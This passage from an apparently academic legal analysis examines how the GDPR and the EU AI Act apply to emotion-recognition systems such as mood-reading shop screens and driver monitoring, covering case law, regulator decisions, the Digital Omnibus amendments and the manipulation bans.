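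The Court of Justice's judgment in *Breyer* (2016) counts against this argument. The Court said that a dynamic IP address, the temporary number an internet provider gives a connection, does not relate to an "identified" person because it does not directly reveal who the person is. Purtova replies that the case concerned logs that websites kept after a visit had ended. During the visit, the address does lead to one particular visitor, much as the camera's measurements relate to one particular shopper while she stands there. Her reading is plausible, and the Court's wording gives it some support. The Court noted that the parties agreed the address did not relate to an identified person, so it had no dispute to resolve on that point.

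The English High Court went further in a 2019 case about police facial recognition in South Wales. It held that the cameras processed the personal data of a man whose face matched nobody on the watch list, because the information distinguished him from everyone else. Unlike a mood-reading screen, however, that system was built to compare faces with stored templates.

A broad reading of the GDPR would also cover an automatic door, which selects one person for treatment at one moment, though hardly anyone wants a privacy notice on it. Fischer (2025), in *GDPR in a Metaversal Post-Digital World*, describes opposing complaints that the GDPR has become a "law of everything" and that it is a "law of nothing" which leaves people's emotion data unprotected. Applying the GDPR to the screen would not ban it, and the right of access would give shoppers little, since the image would be gone before they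 could ask for it.

### Regulators, the Court of Justice and the proposed new definition

National regulators have disagreed about whether smart billboards process personal data. Purtova reports that the Dutch authority decided in 2018 that they do, whereas the Irish authority had taken the opposite view in 2017. The Bavarian authority had reportedly also taken the opposite view, but its opinion is not public. According to Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, the Fraunhofer Institute nevertheless relied on the Bavarian opinion when it described its shop analytics system as anonymous.

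The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, discussed a similar case in its 2020 guidelines on video devices, that of a shop owner who uses video surveillance to tailor adverts to customers' age and gender. If the system only classifies people and creates no templates to identify them, the guidelines place it outside Article 9. They do not place it outside the GDPR, and their discussion of Article 9 suggests that the data are personal. But the example involves an ordinary surveillance system, which may well keep its footage, so it does not settle the case of a screen that deletes everything.

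A closer case is a French dispute from 2025 over cameras that some tobacconists had installed to estimate whether a customer is an adult and show a green or red light. According to Mondaq's *Surveillance or Safeguard*, the cameras work in real time and neither store images nor send them elsewhere. The French regulator, CNIL, still applied data protection law and found the cameras neither necessary nor proportionate, partly because an estimate cannot replace a check of the customer's identity card. Since instant deletion did not make the cameras acceptable to CNIL even though they help to enforce a legal age limit, it is unlikely to do so for cameras that help to sell products.

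The Court of Justice returned to the definition of personal data in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular about possible compensation. It replaced their names with codes and passed comments to the consultancy Deloitte without telling them beforehand. According to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025), the Court held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it, that coded data are not always personal data for whoever receives them, and that the duty to inform people applies when the organisation collects the data.

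The title of Chiara's *Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection Law* (2025) refers to the second holding, that the same record can be personal data for one organisation and not for another. For example, a shop might send labels such as "displeased, aisle 6, 17:42" to the company that supplied the screen. The supplier has no footage and may be right to say that it holds no personal data. The shop does have footage, so the label may still be personal data in its hands, and it would then have to tell customers about the supplier when it films them. The shop therefore cannot rely on the supplier's assurance about its own position to work out what the shop's duties are. The ruling does not decide the dispute over momentary images, because the agency already knew the names of the people who had commented.

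Two months later the European Commission proposed adding a relative test for personal data to the GDPR, as part of its Digital Omnibus package of amendments. Under the new wording of Article 4(1), information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if somebody else could. A new Article 41a would let the Commission specify when coded data cease to be personal for certain organisations. The privacy group noyb (2026) recommended that legislators reject both changes. In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor also urged legislators not to adopt the new definition.

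The amendment would help the screen's supplier more than the shop. A supplier that receives only labels could cite the GDPR itself instead of arguing from a judgment about a bank. The shop would still have to show that it could not identify the customer while its camera was filming her face. Much would depend on whether "identify" means finding out who she is or merely picking her out, which the proposed wording leaves open.

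## From the draft AI Act to the rules now in force (2021–2026)

Disputes about what counts as identifying a shopper would matter less if a law regulated emotion sensing itself. The European Commission took a step towards such a law in April 2021, when it proposed the AI Act. The draft banned a few uses of AI, imposed detailed duties on systems it classed as high-risk, and imposed few on the rest. It classed emotion detection as high-risk when police or border authorities used it. A shop or station operator would only have had to tell people that the system was running.

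Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that this notice would add little where the GDPR applied, since the GDPR already requires operators to inform people. The notice would have been new for systems outside the GDPR. But the draft defined emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, and it copied the GDPR's definition of that term, including the requirement of unique identification. Read literally, the draft's definition therefore did not cover a screen that identifies nobody.

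In a joint opinion that McStay and Urquhart quote, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor called AI that infers people's emotions "highly undesirable" and asked legislators to prohibit it, except for a few well-specified uses in fields such as health and research.

### Driver monitoring and "sensing not storage"

In a 2022 paper, McStay and Urquhart applied the draft AI Act to cars, where EU policy encourages monitoring. A 2019 regulation requires new cars to warn drivers who are drowsy or distracted, and the safety programme Euro NCAP has required driver monitoring for its top rating since 2020. McStay and Urquhart interviewed 13 experts between March and July 2020, for about an hour each on average. Five were working on IEEE's standard for emulated empathy and none was from a carmaker, so the paper's account of the industry comes largely from suppliers,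 advisers and academic observers.

The industry answered privacy concerns by saying that cars sense data but do not store it. This claim has more legal support than the similar assurances about shop screens, because the 2019 regulation requires the mandatory warning systems to delete their data immediately after processing and keep it from third parties. McStay and Urquhart still doubted it. If a car detects that its driver is tiring, it might suggest upbeat music or cool the cabin. Even if the car deletes the face and heart rate data at once, a record of the music or the temperature can remain, and somebody could infer the fatigue from it. The same is true of a shop screen that deletes every image but logs each time it switched adverts because a shopper looked displeased.

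Several interviewees expected carmakers to find other uses for the data. Gary Burnett, an academic expert on driving, thought carmakers disliked sharing it with outsiders but would happily use it for their own marketing. Gawain Morrison of Sensum said carmakers needed a return on the cost of the sensors, and imagined passengers paying perhaps 10% more for a ride without in-car selling. Duncan Minty, an insurance ethics consultant, said insurers could tolerate somewhat inaccurate data when setting prices, though not when rejecting a claim. This weakens the hope that poor accuracy will discourage the use of emotion data.

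McStay and Urquhart gave two reasons for classing emotional AI in cars as high-risk, one of which was safety. The draft classed safety components as high-risk if they were part of products that need an outside assessment before sale, and a driver might crash if a drowsiness warning failed. However, Article 2 of the draft exempted vehicle safety components from nearly all the high-risk duties, because vehicles have their own approval rules. The final Act keeps a similar arrangement, so the classification would have achieved less than the paper suggests.

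Their other reason was that the draft listed remote biometric identification as high-risk, and they expected a car's combined data, from paired phones to steering-wheel sensors, to single out the driver. This applies their 2019 argument to the car, but it fits the category poorly, because the category covers recognising people at a distance by comparing their bodily features, not data from their phones, with a database.

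The draft waived the notice in obvious cases only for chatbots and other systems that interact with people. Emotion recognition had no such exception in the draft and has none now. McStay and Urquhart thought the exception applied, so they also asked when it would be obvious to a driver that a camera was reading emotions.

### What the final Act requires, and since when

The final law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), is considerably stricter. Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Recital 18 gives examples such as happiness, anger and embarrassment, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. The drowsiness warnings that were central to the cars paper therefore do not count as emotion recognition, but a car's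 detection of anger to choose music probably does.

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 44 bases the ban partly on serious doubts about the science, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. Those doubts apply just as much in shops, so the recital's other reason, the imbalance of power at work and in education, better explains why the ban covers only those settings.

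Outside those places, Annex III lists emotion recognition as high-risk. Before selling such a system, the vendor must assess its risks, check its training data, document how it works, make human oversight possible and declare its accuracy. A shop that uses the system must follow the instructions and assign someone to oversee it. A public body, or a company providing a public service, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights, so this duty may apply to a station but not to an ordinary supermarket. The accuracy requirement may achieve less than it appears to if vendors can meet it with scores on labelled test pictures.

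Article 50(3) keeps the duty to inform people. Unlike the draft, the final Act combines it with the high-risk duties. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and the notice duty since 2 August 2026. The high-risk duties do not yet apply. They were also due to start in August 2026, but legislators postponed them in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is separate from the Commission's proposal to redefine personal data. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

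The duties for high-risk AI now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, including emotion recognition, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. One reason for the delay, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains, is that the European standards bodies twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards. They published the first of these, on quality management, in October 2026. The delay may have a lasting effect, because Article 111, as adopted in 2024, largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly.

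### The shop screen aimed at customers

If the supermarket's screen labels customers as pleased or displeased and changes its adverts accordingly, Article 5(1)(f) could be read to ban it, because a shop is a workplace and a customer is a natural person. The Commission rejected that reading in its guidelines of February 2025. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the guidelines apply the ban to workers' emotions but not to customers', so a call centre, for example, may analyse its callers' voices for anger. The guidelines are not binding, as Pingen notes in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), so a court could still take a broader view.

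The supermarket must tell customers, including children, that the system is in use. The European Commission (2026) says in its final guidelines on Article 50 that they must know no later than their first exposure to it. Its examples include a visible notice at every entrance to an exhibition room where a system sorts visitors by age. A small sign on the screen would probably come too late, because the camera may already have read the face of anyone close enough to read the sign.

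The notice required by Article 50(3) doesn't have to state the system's purpose, so a sign could tell shoppers that the system is there without explaining that it chooses adverts based on their expressions. The GDPR separately requires the shop to state the purpose if it processes personal data. National market surveillance authorities will do most of the enforcement, and the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

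From December 2027, the high-risk duties should apply as well. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page, which summarises draft guidelines, gives two similar examples of high-risk systems: software that infers callers' moods, even if it only produces statistics, and cameras that scan a concert audience for signs of aggression. Guessing a customer's gender to personalise adverts is not high-risk, so the Act treats a label such as "displeased" more strictly than one such as "female".

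A vendor might try to avoid having its screen classed as emotion recognition by making it count smiles. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a device that counts a newsreader's smiles is not emotion recognition, since it only observes an expression. But recital 18 allows this only if nobody uses the expression to infer an emotion. If the supermarket treats smiles as evidence that shoppers enjoyed an advert, changing the label from "pleased" to "smiling" should make no difference. The vendor could reply that its software counts smiles and a marketing manager draws the conclusion. Because the definition depends on the AI system's purpose, this reply would be stronger if the vendor sold a general smile counter than if it advertised a measure of enjoyment.

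### The shop screen aimed at staff

The ban applies if the supermarket uses the same software to check whether its cashiers look cheerful. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) reports that the Commission's guidelines give a nearly identical example, in which supermarket cameras track the emotions of staff on the shop floor. The Act makes no exception for cashiers who consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

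This also creates a problem for the version aimed at customers. Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines* points out that, in the call-centre example, tracking customers escapes the ban only if the system does not also track employees. Employees restock shelves and walk past screens all day, so a camera that labels every face will label theirs. Even if those labels were deleted afterwards, the software would still have inferred their emotions. Using face recognition to skip staff would mean scanning every customer too, as with opt-in consent in a station. Detecting uniforms before analysing any face, or turning the camera off during restocking, would be less intrusive, though the system might still analyse an employee wearing a coat.

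### The shop screen without biometric data

The third version has no camera. It infers from the two returned products and abandoned online order in a customer's loyalty account that she is frustrated, and shows her a discount. This inference may be just as intimate, but it does not use biometric data, so the shop has no notice duty under Article 50(3) and Annex III does not list the system as emotion recognition. The GDPR still applies to the account.

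However, a system that leaves out faces can still use biometric data. The Commission's guidelines treat emotion inferences from typing patterns as biometric, and its draft examples include gait and posture. A system that detects frustration in the way a customer paces along an aisle would probably count. So would one that combines her face with her purchases, as McStay and Urquhart predicted in 2019. A vendor could avoid the emotion rules by inferring emotion from context alone, without data about the body. In the cars paper, Randy Soper, a data scientist, similarly suggested inferring drivers' emotional behaviour from the movement and location of their vehicles.

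Horiuchi (2026), in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, criticises laws that treat the same judgement about a person differently depending on the data behind it. He proposes rules that apply whenever technology produces a claim about someone's mental state, links it to an identifiable person, and presents or uses it as evidence. Riskier methods and uses would bring extra duties. His proposal would cover the loyalty account, but not a screen whose labels nobody can link to a person.

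### Biometric data that need not identify anyone

That anonymous screen is also difficult for the AI Act. The final definition of biometric data, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, no longer requires unique identification. It covers personal data, such as facial images, that result from technical processing of bodily or behavioural characteristics. A mood reading taken from a known customer's face can therefore be biometric data under the AI Act even if it is not under the GDPR.

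Recital 14 complicates this, because it says "biometric data" should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR's definition. But it also says that biometric data can be used to recognise emotions, and reintroducing the requirement of unique identification would exclude many of the systems the emotion rules were written for. The Commission's draft examples support the broader reading, since in the call-centre case it does not matter whether the system is meant to identify the customer.

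But under the AI Act, biometric data must still be personal data as the GDPR defines it. If the shop were right that a face analysed and deleted in an instant is not personal data, its screen would use no biometric data and would not be an emotion recognition system. The shop would not have to give notice, the high-risk duties would not apply, and even a version aimed at staff might escape the ban. A vendor could use this one argument to avoid both the GDPR and the AI Act, but both apply if regulators reject it. This largely supports Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's objection to the notice, because nearly every shop that must give one under the AI Act will already have to inform people under the GDPR.

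The Commission's proposed change to the definition of personal data could therefore narrow the AI Act too. A supplier that cannot identify anyone from the labels it receives might argue that it handles no biometric data. That argument would not necessarily free it from its duties as the seller, because the Act's rules depend on what a system is intended to do, and the camera in the shop still analyses faces.

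### Views on manipulation and the ban on manipulative techniques

Even a shop that meets all these duties may use what it learns to influence people. In 2024 McStay and Urquhart, with Vian Bakir, Alexander Laffer and Diana Miranda, published a study of this concern, *On manipulation by emotional AI*. They discussed fictional scenarios of emotional AI in everyday settings with 46 people in ten focus groups, then surveyed about 2,000 UK adults. The focus groups worried about manipulation mainly in social media and in "emotoys", toys that respond to a child's face and voice. They feared that such systems would covertly exploit people's weaknesses and, on social media, damage their capacity for rational thought. Large majorities in the survey shared the concern about both social media and emotoys.

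This is better evidence about manipulation than McStay's 2015 survey, which covered only whether people accepted emotion detection. But it is less useful for understanding shops and streets, because the survey's questions on manipulation were based on the focus groups' concerns about social media and toys. The researchers called for civic protections and proposed dividing manipulation into several kinds that policymakers could address separately.

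The AI Act, by contrast, bans manipulation only where it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic circumstances, with the same harm threshold. This second ban could apply to a toy that uses a child's distress to encourage dangerous behaviour, but probably not to one that uses it to sell accessories.

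Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had criticised the draft's harm test because harm can build up without any single event being serious enough to count. The final Act partly addresses this criticism. Recital 29 includes harm that accumulates over time, and the ban now covers effects on groups, as well as systems that distort behaviour without anyone intending it. But the recital allows ordinary advertising that complies with the law. Focus group participants objected to covert exploitation itself, whether or not anyone could prove significant harm.

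If a supermarket screen detects that a shopper looks sad and advertises chocolate, the ban will almost certainly not apply, because buying an unwanted chocolate bar is not significant harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, with which Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius compare the draft, may be more useful because it has no such harm test. A regulator would instead have to show that the practice fell short of professional diligence and was likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour.
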